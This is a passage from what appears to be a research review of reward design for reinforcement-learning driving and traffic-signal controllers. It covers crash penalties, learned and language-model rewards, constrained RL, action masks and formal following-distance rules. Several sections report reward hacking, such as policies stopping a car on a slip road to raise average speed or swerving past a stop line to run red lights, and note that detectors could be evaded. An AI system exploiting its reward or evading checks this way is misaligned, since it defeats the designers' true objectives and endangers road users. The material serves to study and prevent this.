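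A low crash penalty matters more when a policy can gain by taking risks. Suppose the invented reward also deducts 0.01 points per second, and some overtaking habit saves ten seconds per trip, worth 0.1 points. With a penalty of 50, a crash halfway scores 65 points less than a completed trip, so the habit raises the average score as long as it causes less than one extra crash per 650 trips, or 6,500 km. With a penalty of 1.6 million, the threshold is one extra crash per 16 million trips.

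### Why designers keep the penalty low

A penalty of 1.6 million would stop most policies from learning to drive. A half-trained policy that crashes once every 1,000 km already drives far better than a random one, yet it would lose about 16,000 points per trip on average by driving and nothing by staying parked. Training would push it towards staying parked, where it would gain no driving experience. A single crash would also outweigh the reward from 80,000 perfect trips, which would probably make the value estimates unstable.

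Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should not depend on how good the current policy is. They suggest setting the penalty at its proper value but training with a much smaller one at first and raising it in stages. Under the invented reward, a policy that crashes every 1,000 km gains from driving as long as the penalty is below 1,995. Once it crashes only every 10,000 km, the penalty can rise to almost 20,000. The final stage uses the true penalty, so the smaller penalties used earlier don't change which policy counts as best. Designers could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, as companies do when they fine-tune an imitation model. Knox and colleagues leave it to others to test whether a strict reward is practical to learn from.

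### What later reviews found

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of more recent driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Many of the problems had persisted:

- The simplest safety term is a fixed collision penalty, which is the same for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed.
- Nine of the papers had no term for comfort.
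- Most of the papers simply added the terms together, which gives safety no priority.
- No paper adapted its reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road.

When a reward adds several terms together, a car stuck behind an obstacle can score higher by crashing. One reward that both reviews cover deducted 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, which also ended the trip. If we ignore discounting and any later reward, a car facing an expected wait of more than ten seconds would score higher by driving into the obstacle.

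*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator. The table shows how many papers the review lists under some of the main reward terms.

| Reward term | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 72 |
| Keeping to a target speed | 59 |
| Distance from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
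| Pointing along the lane | 31 |
| Reaching the goal | 26 |
| Smooth steering | 21 |
| Distance travelled | 14 |
| Breaking traffic rules | 7 |
| Sudden changes in acceleration or steering | 4 |

Delavari and colleagues class the terms for lane position and direction as safety terms, but by the standard of Knox and colleagues they are shaping terms, so shaping remains common. More papers reward keeping to the lane centre than reaching the destination. None of the terms in the review concerns fuel or energy. The counts cover which terms designers use but not how heavily they weight them, so we cannot tell from them whether collision penalties have become more realistic.

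### Simpler rewards and graded penalties

Some researchers have gone back to simpler rewards. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, pay for one thing, the percentage of the route completed in each step:

reward = route completed × soft penalties − T

Each soft penalty is a factor between 0 and 1 that stays at 1 unless the car does something like speeding. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, a car that completed 0.2 per cent of the route in a step while speeding would earn 0.1 points. A serious offence ends the trip, so the car loses all the reward it could still have earned. T is an extra deduction of 1 point for a collision or running a red light. Jaeger and colleagues kept it small so that a car early in its training would not lose points overall by starting to drive.

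They compared this simple reward with the shaped reward of Roach, a widely used RL driver for CARLA, which gives points for keeping to a desired speed, position and direction. The benchmark score combines route completion with penalties for offences. When PPO learned from small batches of 256 samples, the shaped reward did better, scoring 34 against 21. With batches of 1,024 samples, the shaped reward fell to 2 and the simple one rose to 38. The policy trained with the shaped reward did not drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car in the right position still earned points.

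Large batches matter because they let developers spread training over many computers. A driver trained with the simple reward on 300 million samples scored 64, or 42 points above Jaeger and colleagues' own run of Roach. A hand-written driver that knew which scenarios were coming scored 73. Reward shaping thus helped small training runs and hindered large ones, at least on this benchmark.

The simple reward still fails the second check, because crashing halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and staying parked scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues require only that the best possible policy be right, and under this reward that policy completes every route without an offence. That is reasonable if training gets close to the best policy, but the reward ranks flawed policies poorly. A policy that completed nine trips in ten and crashed halfway through the tenth would average 94.9 points, more than the 90 scored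 by one that never crashed but always stopped safely after 90 per cent of the route.

Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a more detailed reward, with a collision penalty that depends on severity and on who was hit, plus a continuous penalty for risk. Their example of a risk measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speed.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tried giving collisions a higher cost than traffic violations and basing costs on time to collision, but dropped both ideas. Their simulated car had to overtake on a two-lane highway and turn left at junctions without traffic lights. It earned 1 point per metre and 30 for reaching the goal, while the algorithm kept a separate count of safety costs below a limit. When collisions had the higher cost,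 the car would leave the road to get the lower one instead of learning to avoid collisions, especially where avoiding a collision took a series of actions. Costs based on time to collision sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy. Li and colleagues settled on a cost of 10 for every kind of unsafe event. They mention the rejected versions only briefly and give no figures for them.

Leaving the road is usually better than hitting someone, so a graded penalty matches what people want more closely than a flat one. But it also lets an agent early in training avoid the largest penalty by leaving the road, before it has learned to avoid both outcomes. The penalty of 1.6 million causes the same difficulty, and raising the penalties in stages might help here too.

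### Rewards that a model learns or writes

Designers can also avoid writing the reward by learning it from data. One common method uses choices between pairs of examples. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, for instance, a 2026 paper, applies it to traffic control, with a language model making the choices. A second network, the reward model, gives each example a score r, and the probability that example 1 is the preferred one is

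P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/β))

where β sets how sharply the probability responds to a difference in scores. With β at 1 and scores of 3 and 2, P is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices, and the controller then learns from the scores by deep Q-learning. Because the reward model keeps changing, the software recalculates the reward of every stored experience after each update.

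A learned reward still depends on the designer's judgement. In a car-racing game, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) used 1,429 preferences, each favouring the faster of two laps, to teach a policy to drive fast. The preferences set only the weight on progress. People had chosen all the reward's terms and fixed the other weights.

Language models can also write the reward as code. *DriveMind* (2025) describes Revolve, a system in which a language model writes reward functions in Python. The system tests them on a small set of drives that people have annotated, keeps the best and has the model write more. The code can contain conditions that a person would not have thought of, but it can also be invalid or fit only the annotated drives. In a later version, the system labels its own drives, which could reinforce its biases.

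In a third approach, a language model scores the driving during training. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated highways with two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. The study first compared an ordinary RL policy with the language models driving on their own. Each drove 100 times on each road. The table shows the share of drives without a collision and the average speed.

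| Road | RL policy | Qwen3-14B driving | Gemma3-12B driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 89%, 26.8 m/s | 87%, 22.3 m/s | 91%, 20.7 m/s |
| Highway, simplified | 79%, 26.4 m/s | 72%, 22.6 m/s | 94%, 20.5 m/s |
| Merging | 73%, 27.4 m/s | 31%, 25.6 m/s | 75%, 21.4 m/s |

The language models were instructed to aim for about 30 m/s when it was safe, but Gemma3-12B drove at close to 20 m/s, the bottom of the speed scale. Driving that slowly avoids most encounters with other vehicles in this simulator, so its good safety figures are weak evidence of driving skill.

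Anvar and colleagues then trained RL policies whose reward included a language model's score for each action. They tried adding the score to the ordinary reward, averaging the two, and shifting the scores so that they averaged zero. These policies generally fell between the RL baseline and the language models in both safety and speed, because the scores made the reward favor more cautious driving. Each test used 100 drives and the RL baseline was trained with one seed, so small differences mean little. Larger models might do better.

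*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It trains the car using models that process both images and text, which can distinguish a pedestrian waiting on the pavement from one stepping into the road. A fast model continuously compares the scene with descriptions of good and bad driving, and a much slower one assesses the risk only when a detector spots something important, such as a pedestrian. The slow model takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer, but the car needs neither model after training. In the CARLA simulator, the average collision severity was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest earlier method of this type. Collision rates stayed low even when the researchers removed the explicit collision penalty.

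*DriveReward* (2026) trained a model to predict an existing driving score that combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. A driving model trained only on examples scored 40.2 on a different benchmark, and RL with the predicted score as the reward raised this to 51.4, although the reward model had never seen data from that benchmark. The reward model still took its standard of good driving from the existing score, including any faults in how that score weighs its terms.

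Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true objective, and they consider it unacceptable to trust one blindly for driving. Their checks still apply to learned rewards, since an engineer can have the reward model score recordings of a completed trip, a crash and a parked car, then compare the results.

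## What do learned policies do when the reward is wrong?

Training moves a policy towards whatever behavior earns the most reward, whether or not the designers intended it. When the reward is flawed, the policy may earn a high score in a way that defeats the true objective. Researchers call this reward hacking. They have studied it most closely in simulation, where they can train a policy on one reward and grade it on another.

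### A car that stops on the slip road

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately wrote faulty rewards and varied the size of the network that learned from them. In one experiment, cars join a motorway from a slip road. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a learned policy controls the acceleration of the others. The true objective was mainly a short average commute, but the proxy reward used the average speed of all the cars, which sounds equivalent.

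Small networks learned to merge the car onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. The far more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

Suppose there are 20 cars, one of them on the slip road. If it merges, all 20 drive at 27 m/s. If it stays stopped, the other 19 drive at 30 m/s and the average speed is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5 m/s. Over a kilometre, each of the 19 moving cars saves 3.7 seconds, or 70 seconds in total. Once the stopped car has lost more than 70 seconds, the average commute is longer than if it had merged.

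Stopping earns a higher reward only while few cars are stuck. With two of the 20 cars stopped, the average speed falls back to 27. Knox and colleagues' check on preference order would have exposed this fault on paper only if someone had thought to compare a car that merges with one that never does.

### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three kinds:

- *Weight.* The proxy has the right terms in the wrong balance. For example, a reward for short commutes and gentle acceleration might give acceleration too little weight, which raises emissions.
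- *Concept.* The proxy captures an idea with the wrong measurement, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- *Scope.* The proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period. A city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push congestion into local streets.

They tested nine faulty rewards, four in traffic and five in pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a video game. The table shows the traffic results for networks of increasing size.

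| Kind of error | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Weight | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Concept | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain network size. Only one of the four weight errors did harm, compared with three of the four concept errors and the single scope error. Nine cases are too few to establish that weight errors are less harmful, but the pattern would make sense, because a policy trained with slightly wrong weights is still rewarded for every goal, whereas a policy rewarded for average speed gains nothing by making sure that every car reaches its destination.

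The abrupt falls matter most for safety. An engineer who tests a small version of a policy sees a car that merges properly, and cannot tell from the trend that a larger version will make the car stop. One likely reason for the jump is that there is no gradual route from merging to stopping. A car that merges more slowly holds up the motorway more, so the reward falls before it rises.

Factors other than network size also mattered. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In the video game, longer training eventually lowered the true reward under a weight error that is not included in the count of five. The count therefore probably understates how often a faulty reward does harm.

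In most cases the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated across test runs, but the policies still exploited the difference between them.

### Spotting a policy that has gone wrong

A traffic authority may be unable to measure the true reward, so Pan and colleagues tested whether software could flag a bad policy by comparing it with a trusted one, a small network whose behaviour people had found acceptable. At regular steps in a simulated run, the software compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action and flags large differences.

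Detectors meant to flag bad policies were tested on how often they gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. For the lane-change fault, the best detectors scored 89 per cent. For the car on the slip road, two of the three detectors scored only 53 and 55 per cent, and the third scored 71. Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks. Using a detector's warnings in training could weaken it further, because the policy would also learn to avoid triggering the warnings.

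### Red lights and stop signs in Tartu

Pan and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into their rewards. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes faults that the research team found by accident in their rebuilt version of Gigaflow, which they hope to run on a real car in Tartu.

The simulator uses a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode puts 32 vehicles into a 200-metre square for 20 to 40 seconds, along with parked vehicles and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. The reward follows Gigaflow's, with 0.25 points per waypoint and random penalty weights of up to 1. The reward has no penalty for ignoring a stop sign, because the map records stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line, and give-way signs are much more common in the city.

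The researchers trained two networks, one with a fairly simple design and the other a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each was about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. The simple network trained on 630 years of driving and the Transformer on 57, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. The table shows their scores out of 100 on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator.

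| Routes | Simple network | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The Transformer completed 67 to 84 per cent of its routes and hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points to traffic offences, especially at red lights and stop signs, so the researchers watched recordings of those offences.

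In about 84 per cent of 110 inspected red-light violations, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The policy was trained in a simulator that penalises a car for touching the line during red, but it was tested in CARLA, which penalises a car that is not fully inside the junction when the light changes, even if it has passed the line.

The other 16 per cent, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. In the training simulator, the stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so the policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane, pass the end of the line and drive through on red without the red-light penalty. This is an error of scope, because the reward checked one strip of road instead of the whole entrance to the junction. Small penalties for facing the wrong way along the road did not prevent the manoeuvre.

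Gigaflow committed very few red-light violations, although the Tartu researchers believe its reward treats traffic lights in much the same way. They do not explain the difference. Gigaflow had far more experience and trained on CARLA's own maps, and its simulator may differ in some detail that closes the gap beside the line. Gigaflow is at least a counterexample to the idea that more training always makes a policy exploit its reward more.

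The researchers also watched 117 stop-sign violations:

- In 62 per cent, there was no other vehicle that the car needed to give way to, so it drove on.
- In 24 per cent, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Most of these offences occur because the reward had no term for stopping. The dangerous 14 per cent are harder to explain this way, since the reward did penalise collisions. A likely cause is that the policy trained among copies of itself, which give way when necessary. To test this kind of cooperation, the researchers set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the meetings. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the stop lines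 from the policy changed its behaviour in only one meeting.

The reward didn't include pedestrians' priority either. The policy stopped in 39 per cent of 64 tests with someone waiting at a crossing. When someone was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent of tests, passed behind the person in 71 per cent and drove across in front of them in 15 per cent. Passing close behind is safe in a simulator whose pedestrians never hesitate or turn back, but real pedestrians sometimes do.

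The policy learned to follow some rules without any specific reward for doing so. In 128 tests that required a lane change before a turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once. This is probably because turning from the wrong lane risks a collision, which the reward does penalise.

Because the simulated drivers have different penalty weights, the study also directly tests the effect of wrong weights. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although only about 19 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would include such a driver. All penalty weights above 0.25 for leaving the road produced about the same behaviour. Most of the harm therefore came from penalties close to zero rather than from those that were somewhat too small.

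Some repairs to the reward are simple. The researchers suggest penalising the car for driving through a junction on red, whichever lane it uses, and for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Giving way at a stop line is harder to reward because they have not yet found a general rule that software could use to decide whether a car did so. They suggest learning that behaviour from human driving.

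### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a defence against reward loopholes that nobody has noticed. In its account, designers choose average speed as a proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. That link breaks when a policy does something ordinary drivers never do, such as stopping permanently on a slip road.

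Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy reward relative to a base policy, which is some existing behaviour that people trust. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that the base policy gets into. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Because the correlation depends on which policy is driving, this definition also explains an apparent conflict in the merge experiment. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two rewards when their own learned policies were driving, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one under human-like driving.

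Their main theorem puts a floor under the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. χ² ("chi-squared") measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. It equals the sum of (new policy's share of time)² / (base policy's share of time) over all situation-action pairs, minus 1.

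Suppose a car under the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time standing on the slip road, and the new policy differs only in raising that share to 5 per cent. χ² is then 0.95²/0.99 + 0.05²/0.01 − 1, or about 0.16. If r is 0.6, the proxy has to improve by more than 0.32 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true gain. If the new policy raises the share to 50 per cent, χ² is about 24 and the required improvement is 3.9 standard deviations. If the base policy never stops there but the new one does, χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees no gain.

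During training, a second network learns to distinguish situations the learned policy reaches from those the base policy reaches, which gives an estimate of how unusual each situation is. The software subtracts a penalty for unusual situations from the proxy reward, and PPO trains the policy on the result.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on the merge experiment, with a base policy that imitates the standard model of human driving. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands, where values closer to zero are better. The two penalised versions use the penalty strength that worked best.

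| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Human-like base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

With the full penalty, the policy achieved 84 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, even though the reward it was trained on had been disastrous without the penalty.

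The penalty on actions alone resembles the one in human-regularised PPO. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty can guarantee an improvement in general, because small changes in action can add up and lead to very different situations. This happened in their insulin simulation, where the penalty on actions failed to improve on the base policy. In the traffic test it did almost as well as the full penalty, so anchoring a driving policy to human actions may still work in practice, though without the guarantee.

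Too weak a penalty did much more harm than too strong a one. At half the best strength, some of the five runs appear to have gone back to reward hacking, and at a quarter of it the median true reward was −54. At five times the best strength, the policy still beat the base policy, at −1.85. An engineer who is unsure should therefore err on the strong side, particularly since the researchers picked the best strength by looking at the true reward, which an engineer normally cannot do.

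Even a well-chosen penalty discourages both good and bad behaviour that the base policy never shows. A driving policy held close to human habits would have difficulty becoming much better than people at anything they rarely do.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) extended this idea in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They assumed that the true reward could be any function that has correlation r with the proxy under the trusted policy, and they trained a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these. They derived a formula for the worst reward, so training needs no separate adversary. A narrower version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the gap to the car ahead.

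They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues' implementation gave too little training to the network that recognises unusual situations, so the policy still spent about 0.04 per cent of its time in situations that the trusted policy never entered. The table shows the results for the traffic task. Liu and colleagues use a different reward scale, so the true rewards are not comparable with those in the previous table. The worst cases are in standard deviations of the reward under the trusted policy, which scores zero.

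| Policy | True reward | Worst case, any correlated reward | Worst case, rewards made of commute time, acceleration and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −1,004 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier method | −666 | −19,600 | −0.83 |
| Earlier method, better-trained detector | −799 | −13,500 | −0.45 |
| Robust version | −750 | −268 | −0.06 |
| Robust version, known quantities | −675 | −11,900 | −0.12 |

The robust version achieved about three quarters of the earlier method's improvement in true reward, and its worst case was far better. The third column exaggerates the benefit because it allows rewards that nobody would hold, with enormous penalties for harmless but unusual situations. The last column is closer to a real design problem, and the advantage in it is consistent but modest.

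The method needs a value for r before training, and a wrong guess hurts performance. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. The robust version beat the trusted policy only at 0.3 and 0.4 and did worse at the other seven. The earlier method beat the trusted policy at seven of the nine corresponding settings. However, the researchers picked one of the robust version's two successful values, 0.3, by comparing worst cases, without using the true reward.

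They also suggest estimating r from a sample of situations in which the true reward is known. For driving, people could judge a few thousand recorded moments, which is easier than writing a complete reward. But the sample would come from the trusted policy's driving, so it would not cover situations outside that driving. The traffic evidence for both methods comes from the same simulated merge, where ordinary human driving already avoids the one serious failure.

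### Training on the score that grades the driving

Some developers now use a benchmark score, itself a proxy for good driving, as the reward. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that plans a path from camera images and a route instruction. The model first learned from human driving, then trained with GRPO on a reward built around PDMS, the main score of the NAVSIM benchmark. PDMS rates a planned path on criteria such as collisions and progress. The finished model scored 93.7 on PDMS, the best result at the time, and 88.8 on an extended version of the score.

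A higher score after such training shows that the model has become better at producing paths that the benchmark rates highly. If the test scenes are new to the model, it also shows that this skill carries over to unfamiliar scenes. But it is weaker evidence of better driving than the same score from a model that never trained on it. The car that stopped on the slip road also improved on the measure it was trained to raise, average speed, without driving better.

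The Tartu red-light results show how large this effect could be. If the researchers had trained their policy on CARLA's definition of a red-light violation, most of the 110 violations might have disappeared from the results, and the score would have risen. But the policy would have learned to satisfy CARLA's definition without making streets much safer. Jaeger and colleagues' simple reward also has nearly the same form as the CARLA score used to evaluate it, which may explain part of its advantage over the older shaped reward.

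Sheng and colleagues' ExploreVLA adds a bonus for novelty so that the model can discover good driving that the recordings don't contain. The model predicts what the camera will see if the car follows a path, and the path earns the bonus if that prediction is uncertain and the path's PDMS is high. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty discourages such exploration, because a proxy is least trustworthy in unfamiliar situations. In ExploreVLA, PDMS is the only check on whether an unfamiliar path is safe.

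The better approach depends on how well the score works outside ordinary driving. A check for overlapping vehicles should work almost anywhere if the simulated traffic moves realistically, but Sheng and colleagues say that no existing simulator faithfully captures how a driving scene responds to the car. A term for progress or comfort is more likely to reward the wrong thing in an unusual situation, such as a road blocked by an ambulance.

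Better evidence comes from a measure not used in training, such as the separate benchmark on which the *DriveReward* policy improved. Two benchmarks can still miss the same problems, especially if both rely on similar simulated traffic. Developers who train on a score could also have people review a sample of the drives that gained the most points, as the Tartu researchers did with drives that lost points.

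## How can a learned policy be kept within safe limits?

Engineers cannot count on finding every fault in a reward, so they also add limits that apply regardless of the reward. Constrained RL does this during training by requiring the policy to keep a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit on average. A safety filter checks each action while the car is driving or the signal is running, and blocks or replaces any that breaks a rule. Unlike constrained RL, a filter can rule out particular actions altogether, but only under assumptions about the road that may turn out to be false.

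### A limit on expected cost

In ordinary RL, a collision is a penalty inside the reward, and designers have to guess its size. Constrained RL keeps two totals, the return R and the cost C, and looks for the policy that will

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here E means the average over trips, and d is the cost limit. If each collision costs 1, a limit of 0.01 allows one collision per 100 trips. The usual method puts a price λ on cost, called the Lagrange multiplier. It trains the policy to maximise R − λC and adjusts the price after each round:

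new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (C − d))

The step size η sets how fast the collision penalty λ changes. Suppose λ is 10, η is 100, and the policy collides on 5 per cent of trips when the limit is 1 per cent. The penalty rises to 10 + 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 14. If the higher penalty cuts collisions to 0.4 per cent, the next update lowers it to 13.4. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training searches for the penalty that produces it.

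Because the limit applies to an average, it still permits individual crashes. A policy that collides at random on 1 per cent of trips meets the limit of 0.01. So does a policy that always crashes at one kind of junction, found on 1 per cent of trips, but otherwise drives perfectly. A fleet could have 10,000 collisions in a million trips without exceeding the limit. Some algorithms instead limit the average cost of the worst trips, which is stricter but can still permit crashes. If 0.5 per cent of trips end in a collision, the average cost is 0.005 over all trips but 0.05 over the worst tenth of them.

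A trained policy may also fail to meet the limit. In their simulated driving tests, Li and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 and the cost of each unsafe event at 10. Ignoring discounting, that allows one unsafe event in 1,000 drives. They trained each algorithm once and tested it on 2,000 drives per scenario. The table compares their algorithm, COX-Q, with a basic multiplier method and with ORAC, a recent method that steers exploration towards low-cost actions.

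| Scenario | Outcome | Basic multiplier | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Collisions | 194 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking | Ran out of time | 2 | 887 | 0 |
| Junction, no lights | Collisions | 33 | 18 | 12 |
| Junction, no lights | Ran out of time | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction, no lights | Collisions | 55 | 28 | 21 |
| T-junction, no lights | Ran out of time | 0 | 86 | 5 |

COX-Q collided or left the road in 103 of the overtaking drives, about 50 times as often as the limit allows. The researchers treated the limit as a target to move towards and expected the policy to stay above it. They also note that other cars in this simulator change lanes instantly, without indicating. ORAC was more cautious and failed to finish 44 per cent of the drives, but it collided about as often as COX-Q while overtaking.

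Learned policies are hard to keep within safe limits partly because the network that predicts future cost tends to underestimate it. Training pushes the policy towards actions with low predicted costs, including some whose costs have been underestimated. Crashes are rare, so there is little data to correct the error. COX-Q also caused between 1,123 and 1,794 unsafe events per scenario during training, so this kind of training should still be done in a simulator.

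### Masks and shields

Action masking, which is used on the Nashville gantries, suits a policy that picks from a short list of actions. If a policy would accelerate with probability 0.5, hold its speed with 0.3 and brake with 0.2, and a rule forbids accelerating, the mask removes that option and scales the probabilities of holding speed and braking up to 0.6 and 0.4.

An action can obey every rule now and still make a violation unavoidable later. A formal shield prevents this. Engineers model how the system can change, calculate the situations from which the controller can always keep obeying the rules, and block any action that leads out of them. This is easier for traffic signals than for cars, because most signal rules concern the controller's own choices rather than what drivers do.

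*Rethinking the Design of Human-Centric AI Systems for Deployment in Transportation* (Chen, 2025) applies look-ahead to coordinated signals. The rules set minimum and maximum green times, a fixed order of phases, a fixed cycle length and a limit on how much a phase can change between consecutive cycles. Suppose four phases share a 60-second cycle, each needs at least 10 seconds, and the first has already had 30. Five more seconds may be within its maximum, but would leave 25 seconds for three phases that need 30. Before each choice, Chen's software solves a small optimisation problem to find options that would make the rules impossible to satisfy later, and an action mask removes them.

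Chen also trained a controller that sets the green times for a whole cycle at once. The software replaces an illegal plan with the nearest legal one, a step called projection. If the network proposes green times of 50, 20, 12 and 8 seconds for a 90-second cycle with a 15-second minimum per green, the nearest legal plan is 45, 15, 15 and 15.

The test used ten-minute simulated runs on the three-junction Cologne corridor. The table shows rule violations per run and the average number of cars queuing.

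| Controller | Green too short | Phases out of order | Cars queuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 0 | 0 | 37.0 |
| RL without rules | 98 | 144 | 10.2 |
| RL with mask or projection | 0 | 0 | about 33 |

The rules removed most of the learned controller's advantage, so Chen tested each one separately. The fixed order of phases alone raised the queue from 10.2 to 28.6 cars. The maximum green time raised it to 16.7, and the minimum green time only to 10.7. The unconstrained controller broke the minimum about 98 times in ten minutes for almost no benefit. A town could reasonably keep the minimum green time, which gives people time to react and cross, and relax the fixed order, which mainly makes signals predictable.

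Obeying the rules did not guarantee shorter queues or fewer near misses. On a simulated network of 36 junctions in Strongsville, Ohio, both constrained controllers again broke no rules, but their queues were 803 and 816 cars, compared with 690 under the fixed timetable. Training there was unfinished because a single ten-minute episode could take 32 minutes to simulate. On the Cologne corridor, average time to collision did not differ significantly among the controllers.

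### A following distance with a proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known set of formal rules for cars. It came from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. RSS quantifies the legal duty to take reasonable care, starting from five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The rules apply to any planner, so they can be used to filter a learned policy's actions.

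For two cars in the same lane, the safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car's speed is v₁ and the front car's is v₂. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the rear car might accelerate during it. The rear car can count on braking at b, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, while the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 15.4 m while responding and reaches 31.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124 m to stop. The front car stops in 56 m, so the safe gap is about 83 m. If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², it stops in 83 m and the safe gap falls to about 42 m. The common two-second rule would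 give 60 m.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car has the response time ρ to react, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction from one safe moment to the next. Because d already allows for the worst case during the response and the braking, a car that always responds this way cannot hit the one in front.

The guarantee holds only if these numbers are right. Suppose the rear car keeps 42 m and the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8. The front car stops 6 m sooner, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 31 km/h. If instead worn tyres cut the rear car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², the worst-case impact is at about 65 km/h. Formal verification does not remove this dependence. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states separate safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards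 each other, and separates the two cases by assuming that a car stops fully before it shifts into reverse.

### A distance rule on a simulated highway

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distance rule to mask the car's actions, which are to speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane. Software checks the gaps to the cars in front and behind, in the car's own lane and the next one, and looks up the permitted actions in a table. If only the gap to the car directly ahead is too short, the car may slow down or change lane.

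The researchers trained 11 networks, one with all four actions available and the others with one or two missing. When the mask rejects a choice, a network trained without that action takes over, which should lead to better choices among the remaining actions. The table shows the percentage of test drives without a collision. In the "simple check", one network takes its highest-valued action that passes a safety test.

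| Scenario | RL, no safeguard | Constrained RL | Simple check | Mask with 11 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Merging | 97.3 | 57.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Exiting | 62.1 | 40.0 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 5.0 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 92.9 |
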